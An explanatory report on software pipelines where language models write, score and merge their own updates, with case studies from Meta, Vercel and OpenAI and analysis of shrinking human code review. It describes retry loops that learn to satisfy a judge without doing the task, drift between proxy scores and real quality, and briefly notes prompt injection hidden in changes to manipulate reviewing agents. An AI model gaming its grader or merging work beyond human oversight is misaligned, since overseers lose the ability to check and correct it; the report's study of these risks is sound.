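# Pipelines that write, judge and merge their own updates: the risks of removing human review

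## How a pipeline that merges its own updates works

A self-merging pipeline is a software system in which a language model (the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT and Claude) writes a change to something the system maintains, and a second model call scores the change. If the score is high enough, the change goes live without a person reading it first. The change, or *update*, may be code, a prompt, a page of documentation, an article in a reference work, or the stored instructions of an *agent*, a language model that can also use tools such as a file editor or a command line.

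Such pipelines grew out of ordinary software practice. A programmer who wants to alter shared code opens a *pull request* (Meta calls it a diff), which sets out the proposed change line by line for a colleague to review. Once the colleague has asked for any repairs and approved the change, it *merges*, meaning it becomes part of the live version. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a pull request can merge automatically once all required reviews and status checks have passed, according to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*. This changes little if one of those reviews must come from a person. The kind of *auto-merge* that matters for safety is the kind where no condition requires a person's approval. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI that works almost this way. Its coding agent, Codex, wrote all of the roughly one million lines in the product.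 People may review pull requests but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own.

The model that does the scoring is the *judge*. Teams use one partly because much of what they care about has no mechanical test. A program can verify that a file parses or that a link resolves, but it cannot tell whether an explanation misleads, or whether a new instruction states a general rule or only fits last week's test case. Even Wahi (2026), who argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that judges should not have the final say, calls them the only scalable option for assessing meaning. Teams also use judges because there are too many updates for people to read. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of diffs per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents behind most of the rise, while the share reviewed within a day fell. But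 a judge does not read everything either, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) points out that what it sees depends on who built the check.

### One update, from trigger to merge

In *Admitted Is Not Effective*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2026) built a loop that edits the list of written rules in its coding agents' prompts. The loop is small enough to follow from end to end. The agents worked through reported problems in two Python projects, with one pull request per problem.

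Every ten pull requests, a separate agent looks back over the plans, review comments, test runs and current rules. (In other pipelines, a failing test or a timer starts the process.) The agent then proposes to add, replace, delete or merge rules, and normally has to cite at least two review comments as evidence. One rule adopted this way told the coding agents to prefer a project's own file-tree methods to Python's general-purpose ones.

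Next, the pipeline runs *deterministic checks*, which use code rather than a model's opinion to reach a verdict. In this pipeline, they confirm that the cited comments exist, that the proposal shares no six-word sequence with the reviewer's hidden prompt, and that no stage of the pipeline gets more than three edits at once. After these checks, the judge reads the proposal for contradictions and duplicates. It also assesses whether the cited comments show the problem in two separate changes and whether the rule is specific enough to follow. This judge returns a verdict, while others return a number that the pipeline compares with a pass mark.

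Together, these conditions form the *gate*, of which the judge is one part. Of 89 proposals, 55 passed. Eight failed because they cited comments that did not exist, 25 because the evidence was thin, and one because it contradicted another rule. The rules that pass go into the next version of the list, and the following ten pull requests run under it. A permanent log records every decision and the reason for it. The proposing agent is also told which of its last proposals failed and why, so the gate's decisions affect the next round through both the new list and this feedback.

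Nothing in this loop checks whether a rule helped before keeping it. Wahi ran loops that rewrite prompts for contract review and code assessment, and added such a check. In these loops, a proposed edit goes in only if it passes both the mechanical checks and the judge's review. It stays in only if the share of training cases that the system gets right does not fall. If that share falls, the model that writes the edits gets up to three attempts to repair the edit. If they fail, the pipeline restores the last good version.

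R can rise because the edits suit only the training cases, which the models that write the edits have seen. The usual remedy is a *holdout*, a set of test cases hidden from the part of the pipeline that writes updates. Wahi splits the cases once, at the start, and returns only a single pass rate from the held-out part. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues held out 120 reported problems and scored the agents' solutions with tests that no agent could see. Under the original rules, the agents solved the problem in 62 of 240 runs. After ten rounds of learning, they solved it in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. The pipeline did not measurably improve, even though 55 edits had passed a working gate.

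### The judge's two errors, and the proxy score

A judge's *false-accept rate* is the share of defective updates it accepts, and its *false-reject rate* is the share of sound updates it rejects. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) gives an example involving merge conflicts, which arise when two people change the same lines, so that software cannot combine their work. The judge graded 292 proposed resolutions that human assessors had already labelled as desirable or not.

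| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution is desirable | correct accept: 64.6% | false reject: 35.4% |
| Resolution is undesirable | false accept: 0% | correct reject: 100% |

This judge is strict. It accepted no bad resolutions and rejected about a third of the good ones. Strictness is safer for an unattended pipeline, since a false reject wastes time or loses an improvement, while a false accept puts a defect into the live version. But the zero false-accept rate applies only to those 292 cases. The same study also ran a deterministic check on whether resolutions still parsed and kept their structure, and the judge had accepted four of the five that failed.

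The number of defective updates that merge depends on how many the pipeline writes as well as on the judge's false-accept rate, the share of defective updates it approves. Suppose a pipeline writes 1,000 updates a week, 100 of them defective, and the judge's false-accept rate is 10%. Then 10 defective updates merge each week. If 300 of the 1,000 are defective, 30 merge at the same false-accept rate.

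Pipelines often try to raise the average of verdicts like these over many cases. This average is called the *proxy score* because it stands in for the quality people want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses J for a system's expected real quality, Ĵ for its expected proxy score, and g = Ĵ − J for the gap between them. A judge that adds half a point to every score still ranks updates correctly, so the gap is harmless in a pipeline that only compares updates with each other, but it lets weaker updates through if there is a fixed pass mark. If the judge's errors favour some updates over others, the pipeline can raise Ĵ by producing more of the favoured kind, while J may stay the same or fall. *Drift* is a gap that grows in this way over many updates.

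In practice nobody observes J directly. A holdout scored by independent tests is an approximation to it, and only as good as the tests.

### What the pipeline may change

Code is the easiest thing to update with such a pipeline because anyone who knows the language can read the change, tests can check it, and version control can restore the previous state. But a bad update gets harder to undo over time. Lopopolo found that Codex copies patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, so reverting a bad update merged a month ago may leave behind later code that copied it.

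Documentation and reference text are just as easy to read and restore, but fewer tests apply to them. Lopopolo's team automatically checks the structure and cross-links of its documentation, and an agent regularly looks for pages that no longer match what the code does and opens pull requests to fix them. The structure and link checks can't establish that the corrected pages are accurate.

The effects of prompts and stored instructions are hard to predict from their wording, even though they are short and in plain language. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues planted two harmless rules to find out whether their coding agents would follow them. The agents complied with a rule to add one comment per changed file in 65% of files, and with a rule to add a note in every changed function in 16% of functions. Both rules named a single concrete action, and it is not obvious from the wording that compliance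 with one would be four times higher. The loop could also delete rules, but it removed none across 40 rounds of editing.

Some loops update a model's *weights*, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a model gathers or generates its own training data, filters it, trains on the result and evaluates the outcome without continuous human supervision. A reviewer cannot read a weight update the way they would read a paragraph. Undoing an update means restoring an earlier saved copy of the model, which also discards every useful change made since.

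Wahi discusses *selection* alongside weights and persistent text. In selection, the model doesn't change. It writes several candidates, and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest score.

| | What persists | What a person can inspect | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | a saved model | parameters, which are hard to interpret | a model may be able to represent a behaviour and still not learn it |
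| Selection | the scorer and the selection procedure | the candidates and the choice among them | more candidates expose rarer scoring errors |
| Persistent text | a versioned document | every line added, removed or revised | a small edit can have large effects |

There is a mathematical limit on how far selection can move the outputs. If the pipeline keeps the best of n candidates, the KL divergence (a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are) between the new and old output distributions is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for sixteen candidates. A cap on the length of a prompt edit gives no comparable guarantee, because even one added line may change the outputs a great deal.

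The table is not a safety ranking. In the same paper, Wahi works through a toy system with five possible outputs and a faulty scorer. When the scorer overrates rare, bad outputs, picking the best of 4,096 candidates lowers real quality to about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a restricted adjustment meant to resemble a prompt edit finishes at 0.60. When the scorer instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the prompt-like adjustment lowers quality from 0.31 to 0.04. The system involved no language model, so the results show that text edits can go badly wrong under a bad scorer, but not how often they do.

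### Commenting, approving and optimising

The same judge can hold three quite different positions in a pipeline, and evidence about one position does not carry over to the others.

In the mildest arrangement, the judge only comments. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sells a code-review tool that works this way. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, people still decide what to approve, and the share of the company's own pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% once the tool was in use. GitHub's assistant, Copilot, also comments by default without approving. A human reviewer may still catch a bug that the judge misses.

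A judge that approves low-risk updates takes over part of the decision. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the number a repository requires. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths. Approving an update is still separate from merging it. Stark describes a bot at the company Ona that approves low-risk changes but leaves merging to a person. At the web company Vercel, an agent does both, according to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026). Cloudflare's reviewing agents can block a merge as well as approve one. The power to block is safer on its own because it can waste time but cannot let a defect in.

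The remaining arrangement is the *closed loop*, in which accepted updates shape the next round of proposals and the pipeline keeps what scores well. The pipeline then optimises for its judge's scores, even if nobody intended it to. Adding retries can turn the approving arrangement into a closed loop without the team noticing. In Wahi's pipeline, each rejection goes back with its reason to the model that wrote the edit, which tries again with the earlier objections still in its context. Wahi concedes that such a retry loop can end up satisfying the grader rather than doing the task. Lopopolo's team uses the same mechanism for code, having Codex revise each pull request until all the agent reviewers approve it.

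Anthropic's rise from 16% to 54% measures how much the tool gives a human reader to consider. It doesn't include a false-accept rate, so it can't show how well the tool would work without that reader. It is still tempting to use such a figure for that purpose because the same judge may do both jobs. Adams and colleagues, for example, describe a single model-based reviewer at Meta that both writes comments and makes accept decisions.

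An approving judge's record has a different limit, because it comes from updates that a team had already picked out as low-risk, and usually from updates that no search process had tuned to the judge. A closed loop changes the kind of updates the judge receives. Wahi points out that a class of mistakes can be too rare to affect a judge's measured agreement with human labels and still come to dominate what an optimiser produces. Conversely, one of Wahi's loops more than tripled a judged score with no gain in accuracy, but that result doesn't show how often a judge would err on routine updates whose author never receives its verdicts.

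## What human review was doing, and how it is shrinking

A tool that only comments on changes leaves a human reader in place. To decide whether a pipeline can manage without that reader, a team needs to know what the reader was doing. Review finds bugs, but it also helps a team agree on what to build, teaches programmers about code they did not write, and makes a named person responsible for letting a change in. An automated judge can do part of each job, though it can do much more of the bug-finding than of taking responsibility.

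| Job of review | What a judge can take over | What stops when no person reads the update |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | much of it, especially bugs visible in the changed lines | catching problems that depend on unwritten knowledge of the product |
| Agreeing on what to build | comparing the update with a written plan | deciding whether the team wants the update at all |
| Spreading knowledge | writing summaries and explanations | learning by reading closely and discussing |
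| Making someone accountable | recording what passed and why | a person's agreement to this particular update |

### What reviewers catch

Two Microsoft studies that predate coding agents suggest that review finds fewer bugs than people assume. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird interviewed and surveyed developers and managers and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. People mainly wanted review to find defects, but it found fewer than they expected and did more to spread knowledge, keep colleagues aware of each other's work and produce alternative solutions. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) argued that reviews often miss functional problems that should block a change, and reported that only about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect.

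Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly points out that the 15% is the share of review comments about defects, not the share of defects that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers leave 100 comments, 15 of which each identify a different defect. They caught nearly all the defects if the changes contained 16, but only a tenth if the changes contained 150. Greiler has also said, in Communications of the ACM, that very few of the Microsoft comments she studied concerned bugs, but that also doesn't show what share of the bugs reviewers caught.

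Measuring bug detection requires changes known to contain bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 such pull requests from the histories of 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge. In the other half, someone found the bug later, and the researchers traced it back to the pull request that introduced it. They then gave each pull request to AI review agents without saying that it contained a bug. In its first five comments, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found only after the merge.

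In the same paper, human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs, and humans and the best agent together caught 82.1%. The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed, so the 50% does not measure reviewers' skill. The 82.1% is the caught half plus the 64.2% of the missed half that the agent found. The benchmark excludes bugs that nobody ever found and does not score false alarms.

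The differences between kinds of bug are more useful. Humans did much better than agents on maintainability problems, with an odds ratio of 2.7 (a value above 1 favours humans), but worse on severe bugs (0.45) and reliability bugs (0.59). Part of this may come from how the researchers gathered the bugs, since after a merge people are more likely to report a severe bug than awkward code.

Agents also did better when the bug was visible in the changed lines than when finding it took wider knowledge of the project. In two large private repositories, only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source set, and the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports an engineer's example of a bug that takes this wider knowledge to find. An AI-written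 change fixed the intended problem but broke the way people nearly always view mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone in, so human involvement doesn't guarantee that such bugs are caught in time either.

### Agreement, knowledge and accountability

A change can work correctly and still be one the team doesn't want. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company, and 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed. More developers agreed than disagreed that authors discuss design with them less in advance, so review may be the first time anyone asks whether the change is a good idea. One interviewee said language models add code for needs that might never arise. He often asks authors whether they meant to include it, and they often say no.

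A team could give a judge the same question, but the judge could answer it only if someone had written down what the author and the team intended. Another interviewee, an engineering manager, asks his team to attach to each change a plan explaining the design and the reasons for it. A judge can check the code against such a plan. But if a model wrote the plan and nobody read it, the check shows only that two pieces of generated text agree.

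Sharing knowledge is harder to hand over to agents, because people have to end up with the knowledge. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can write explanations and update documentation at every merge, and that this spreads knowledge more reliably than a busy colleague's passing comments. This would produce more text, but people may not read it, and reading was how they learned from review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% said that their review conversations feel less like mentoring than they did before AI-assisted coding, while 19% disagreed. Respondents were split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up an understanding of the codebase (43% to 38%). One interviewee had built a review agent but would not let it run by itself every day, because reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

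A judge can log its reasons, but it can't be held accountable by a customer or a court. Monperrus accepts this for regulated code, where he would keep a named human approver. But a named approver provides less accountability if the author can't explain the change. Developers in the survey reported that this happens more often than before (49% to 26%), and one described asking authors why they had done something and being told that the AI did it and they left it like that. A team can also make one person responsible for the whole pipeline, but that person will have agreed to the gate and probably won't have seen the update that caused the trouble.

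### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It put no limit on what its engineers could spend on AI tools, so the paper treats the gains as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

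The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then its own labels marked about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
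| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |

Not all of the doubling comes from AI, since output also rose for company-wide reasons. The main estimate of the gain tied to each developer's own use of AI is 1.46 times. Other statistical methods give smaller figures, one of which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The authors note that none of their checks measures what the extra code was worth.

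The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read the code in those pull requests, but a silent approval leaves no evidence that they did.

The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review and, late in the period, by starting to approve some automatically. Careful review itself stayed slower than it had been. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished. For pull requests that received written human comments, that time rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, and it was still around 73 in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and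 then fell.

### Why steady merge and revert rates prove little

The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85% over the whole period, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. These figures are not enough to conclude that nothing was lost when human review shrank.

But the merge rate depends on both the quality of the proposals and the strictness of the gate, and both were changing. Suppose developers open 100 pull requests, 12 of them defective, and reviewers reject 10 of the 12. Ninety merge, two of them with defects. A year later, 30 of every 100 are defective, and a more lenient gate rejects only 10 of the 30. The merge rate is still 90%, but 20 of the merged pull requests now have defects. He and colleagues make the same point about their own figure, and put more weight on what happened after the merge.

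Reverts are better evidence because they come later, but a revert happens only if someone notices the problem, traces it to a particular change, and chooses to undo that change instead of patching it. Undoing a change gets less attractive as other code comes to depend on it. People who read less of the code have fewer chances to notice a problem before users do. Some damage, such as a fourth copy of an existing function, never leads to a revert.

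In the model, a given developer at April 2026 levels of AI use has 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Reverts therefore make up a smaller share of pull requests, even though there are more of them. The count is more relevant than the share for someone deciding how many incidents the on-call staff can handle.

The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored work soon after merging it. In the seven days after an AI-authored pull request, the developer who submitted it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. The developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so the extra fixes seem to come mostly from developers being busier. The data did not show which files each change touched, so a later fix can't be firmly linked to an earlier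 change. These measures are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they would probably miss a slow decline, which the researchers don't rule out.

### Beyond one company

In public GitHub projects, however, human review of agent-written code has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for code written by people.

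How much oversight this represents depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. The researchers found both ways of counting defensible.

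The evidence from AI laboratories about their own code is self-reported, including Lopopolo's account of the OpenAI product that Codex wrote and Anthropic's account of its review tool. Both companies sell coding agents, and Lopopolo's account covers a single product, so we can't infer from either account what is normal at a laboratory.

### Was review already a formality?

Monperrus argues that requiring a person to review AI-written code gives only the appearance of assurance. A model can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing errors that appear only when someone runs the full test suite or traces data through the program. These errors are hard to see by reading the changed lines. Reviewers approve the code because it looks right, the tests pass, and a proper check would take too long. As agents write faster, the queue grows and reviewers read more hurriedly. He proposes having a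 separate agent review each change and bring in a person when that agent is unsure or the change crosses a set risk threshold. Newman and colleagues report that the software company StrongDM has already gone further, instructing its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

The paper is a position piece with no new data, and its evidence is uneven. Its claim that people miss deep bugs relies on Czerwonka and colleagues, whose figure for comments does not measure how well reviewers detect bugs. Its case for agents' abilities relies heavily on benchmarks in which they repair reported issues, which is a different task from spotting an unreported bug in someone else's change. It also calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Yang and colleagues found that their best agent took 9.8 minutes on average, and they warn that agents' behaviour varies from run to run.

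Monperrus also concedes that a reviewing model may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, and that an attacker could hide instructions in a change to manipulate the reviewing agent. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. The remaining dispute is over routine changes, which are the majority. His opponents hold that someone should be responsible for every merge, and some projects' rules already require a human reviewer for each one.

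Practitioners' accounts partly support both sides. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and analysed 2,590 survey responses from a random sample at the same company. Asked what had changed since AI-assisted coding began, 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said that lots of people just rubber-stamp pull requests, which is close to what Monperrus describes.

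Yet the remedies these developers rated most helpful were ways to improve human review. They wanted authors to check their own changes before asking for a review, and they wanted more context on what a change was for. Dropping human review was not among the 14 non-AI strategies listed, which weakens the ranking as support for keeping it. The survey also gives little evidence that AI review will relieve the pressure. Developers who used AI to review were slightly more likely to have trouble keeping up, perhaps because overloaded reviewers have more reason to try it. Only 9% of those invited gave usable responses, and they all worked for one company.

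Agarwal and colleagues studied the dispute using articles and Reddit threads by practitioners. They sampled 3,100 of 38,709, used language models to label the arguments in them, and then worked out by hand a diagram of 67 proposed links between 26 factors. One proposed chain of links bears on the charge that review is a formality. A heavier load leads people to read less closely, so they understand less of the codebase and get less practice at reviewing, which makes their next review worse. If this is right, overload produces empty approvals, and the problem gets worse the longer the overload lasts. A team that saw this happening could take it as a reason to drop human review or to cut the load.

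The diagram is explicitly a set of hypotheses about cause and effect. Its sources over-represent early adopters and include companies promoting their own products. One document credits CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, with catching about 82% of planted bugs, but that figure depends on how hard the bugs were to find, which was up to whoever planted them. Vendors' surveys deserve similar caution, since a company that asks whether review is a bottleneck often sells a product meant to fix it. The practitioners disagreed about whether automated review improves quality and security, and the diagram marks both links as contested.

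The records that He and colleagues studied suggest that some reviews were a formality and others were not. Before the mandate, about half of all pull requests were already getting approval without comment, but about 39% were getting written comments from a person. That 39% share later fell by nearly half.

### Evidence that could settle it

The figures from He and colleagues are not enough to settle the question, because human review shrank at the same time as AI review spread, the models improved and the code became mostly machine-written. A fair test would randomly assign updates of the same kind to review by the judge alone, by the judge and a reviewer with an ordinary workload, or by the judge and a reviewer with enough time to read properly. Some months later, assessors who did not know which group an update came from would inspect a sample from each group for defects, whether or not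 users had reported them.

If all three groups had similar numbers of serious defects, human review was adding little for that kind of update, at least as a way of finding bugs. If only the group with unhurried reviewers did better, review can catch defects but overloaded reviewers miss them, and both sides would be partly right. If ordinary reviewers also reduced defects, their work would be more than a formality. An easier test is to plant known bugs in changes awaiting review and count how many reviewers approve without comment.

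The researchers would need to measure knowledge separately, because a codebase can be free of defects even if nobody on the team understands it. They could ask members of each group to explain or repair the code some months later, without help from the agent that wrote it. Newman and colleagues asked people to judge their own understanding of the codebase, but people who have stopped reading code may not know what they are missing.

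Experiments can answer only some questions about accountability. One could test the claim in Agarwal and colleagues' diagram that people review more carefully when the team holds a person responsible for the result. But the team itself has to decide who should answer for an update that harms someone, and it has to do so before it turns on auto-merge.

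## Deciding which updates may merge without a person

A team can let low-risk updates merge automatically and have people review the rest, and He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review. But the pipeline has to sort the updates before anyone has read them. If it classes a dangerous update as low-risk, nobody will review that update before it merges.

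Pipelines still rarely merge updates without a person's approval. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) reports 54 such merges in the repositories it covers, or 0.07%. The detailed accounts come from a few companies describing systems they built themselves. These companies chose what to measure and publish, and no one has independently checked their figures.

### How RADAR sorts changes at Meta

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) is Meta's system for approving and merging low-risk diffs. Adams and colleagues at Meta describe rules that depend first on where a diff came from.

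Some diffs come from a *codemod*, a program that makes one kind of edit across many files, such as replacing an old function call with a new one. If the codemod is deterministic, engineers approve it once, and its diffs merge without a model reading each one. If a language model writes the edits, they may vary from diff to diff, so each diff goes through the full set of checks. Other diffs come from RACER, Meta's coding agent, which works from *runbooks*, each a stored prompt for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. The remaining diffs come from people.

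| Source | What Meta vets beforehand | Usual risk threshold | Model reads each diff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | the codemod itself | none | no |
| AI codemod | the codemod's configuration | P20 | yes |
| RACER runbook | its record over 60 days | P20, or P50 for runbooks on an approved list | yes |
| Person | the author's role, experience and on-call cover | P5 | yes |

Some code is off limits to all four: open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes–Oxley rules on financial reporting, and code that already needs an extra review.

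The thresholds are based on the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's prediction of how likely a diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident (a failure in the live service). P5 admits the 5% of diffs with the lowest predicted risk, P20 the lowest 20%, and P50 the lowest 50%. Diffs written by people get the strictest threshold, probably because a runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, while a person's diff could make any kind of change. Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds, and one has loosened its threshold for bots so much that the score hardly filters their diffs.

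A percentile is a relative measure. If agents began writing riskier code across the board, the safest half would get riskier too, and P50 would still admit it unless Meta had fixed the scale to an older set of diffs. The score also has to be trained on past incidents, and people presumably reviewed most of the diffs that caused them. A low score may therefore mean that similar diffs rarely caused trouble after human review, whereas a team that plans to drop review needs to know how often they would cause trouble without it.

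Next, a language model checks the changed code for safe kinds of change, such as formatting, extra logging or new tests, and for signs of risk, such as a likely bug, a security hole or a large structural change. It can accept the diff only if every change is of a safe kind and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the diff to a person. Meta chose the threshold of 8, and Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model is correct at that level, so it can't be read as an 80% chance of being right.

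Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must also have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and merged enough diffs for this record to be meaningful. The paper doesn't give the minimum number of diffs. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently if one has a history of reverts. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. It also excludes any with certain words in their names, including "test", so that no bot alters the test infrastructure unsupervised.

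Each runbook also has a daily cap, from 10 diffs up to 2,000 for those with the best records. The cap limits the damage a runbook with a good record could do before anyone noticed it had broken, for example after an upgrade to the underlying model. A cap of 2,000 is not very tight, since a fault that went unnoticed for two days could be in 4,000 diffs.

An approved bot diff waits for a set time before it merges, and a person can reject it during the wait. If a human author's diff passes a first stage, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also passes a stricter second stage, nobody has to review it.

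RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. They report that the diffs it merged were reverted at one third the rate of other diffs and led to production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

### The trouble with comparing revert rates

These ratios don't show that dropping human review was harmless. RADAR picks diffs that look unlikely to cause trouble, so they should have fewer reverts and incidents than other diffs whether or not anyone reviews them.

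Suppose Meta would revert 3% of its higher-risk diffs and 0.5% of its low-risk ones if people reviewed them all, but 1% of the low-risk ones if nobody reviewed those. Skipping review would then double the low-risk revert rate, yet the unreviewed diffs would still be reverted a third as often as the others, the same ratio as RADAR's.

Sorting can produce very large gaps of this kind. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags the riskiest 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of diffs contain the remaining 40% of incident-causing diffs, so an unflagged diff is about 13 times less likely to cause an incident than a flagged one, before anyone changes how either group is reviewed. RADAR's thresholds are mostly much stricter, and it also filters by source, file and type of change. The one fiftieth could be largely the result of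 good sorting.

The paper publishes only ratios, so a reader can't tell how many incidents a doubling would mean. If low-risk diffs almost never cause incidents, a team might accept twice that rate to save its reviewers' time.

The choice of denominator also makes the results look better. Adams and colleagues calculate both rates over all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge. If none of that 38% led to a revert or an incident, the revert rate among the diffs RADAR merged was about 1.6 times the reported figure, or a little over half the rate of other diffs instead of a third. The incident rate would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other diffs.

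According to a footnote, Meta's experts examined each incident by hand. The footnote seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is more relevant than the ratios, but it depends on Meta's own staff judging, in hindsight, what a colleague would have noticed.

Meta also loosened one threshold from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety held steady. They give no separate figures for before and after the change. Judging its effect requires figures for the diffs between P25 and P50, which used to go to a person, but the published ratios average these with the safer ones.

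The paper acknowledges that diffs were not assigned to RADAR at random. A team with a numeric threshold can fairly easily make a better comparison, between diffs just inside the threshold and diffs just outside it. These have nearly the same predicted risk, but only those inside can skip review. If the unreviewed diffs just inside P50 did no worse than the reviewed diffs just outside it, that would be much stronger evidence than a comparison with every other diff in the company.

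### Vercel's two labels

Vercel uses a simpler scheme for one large repository, which contains the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards and receives over 400 pull requests a week. Phamous and colleagues report that Google's Gemini language model reads each pull request's title, description and changed lines and labels it HIGH or LOW risk.

HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers changes such as styling, tests, documentation and features that are still switched off. The model must quote lines from the change as evidence before labelling it, which is meant to stop it from relying on a reassuring title. An agent then approves LOW changes. The label describes how much harm that kind of change could do. Phamous and colleagues mention no further step in which a model checks whether a LOW change is correct, whereas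 RADAR's model reviewer looks for bugs.

Two hard rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always rated HIGH, and a person must always review changes to paths listed in CODEOWNERS, a file in which a team names the people responsible for particular parts of the code. First-time contributors also never get automatic approval.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the classifier only recorded its labels, and the team spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt until it judged the labels accurate enough. In the second, the agent posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could click a link to say it was wrong. In the third, a LOW label replaced human approval, though engineers could still ask for a review.

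Vercel decided beforehand to end the experiment if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if the live site had more than 7.2 rollbacks per week, or if the team's mood turned against it. Setting limits in advance is a good idea, since a team enjoying faster merges can easily explain away a few bad weeks. But the revert limit was very loose. Exceeding it would have taken 35 reverts among the 671 unreviewed changes. The 1.7% baseline also came from all pull requests, including risky ones. Reviewed low-risk changes had a revert rate of 0.39%, so the rate for low-risk changes could have risen thirteenfold without ending the experiment. Vercel also refers to a 1% safety threshold for the unreviewed group, which is a much more useful limit.

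Phamous and colleagues report that 58% of pull requests now merge without a human reviewer and the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that were reviewed.

Some of the better evidence for sorting changes by risk comes from the ones people still review. The wait for a first review of large HIGH-risk pull requests fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. The share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. This could be because reviewers had more time, with about five pull requests a week each instead of 13, or because they knew from the agent's warning comment where to look. But the share of HIGH-risk changes that reviewers rubber-stamped barely changed, going from 12.4% to 11.9%, and the one rollback linked to an incident came from a change that the classifier had marked HIGH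 and a person then approved.

### What zero reverts in 671 can show

Vercel's comparison is fairer than Meta's because all 1,184 changes had the LOW label. It is also small.

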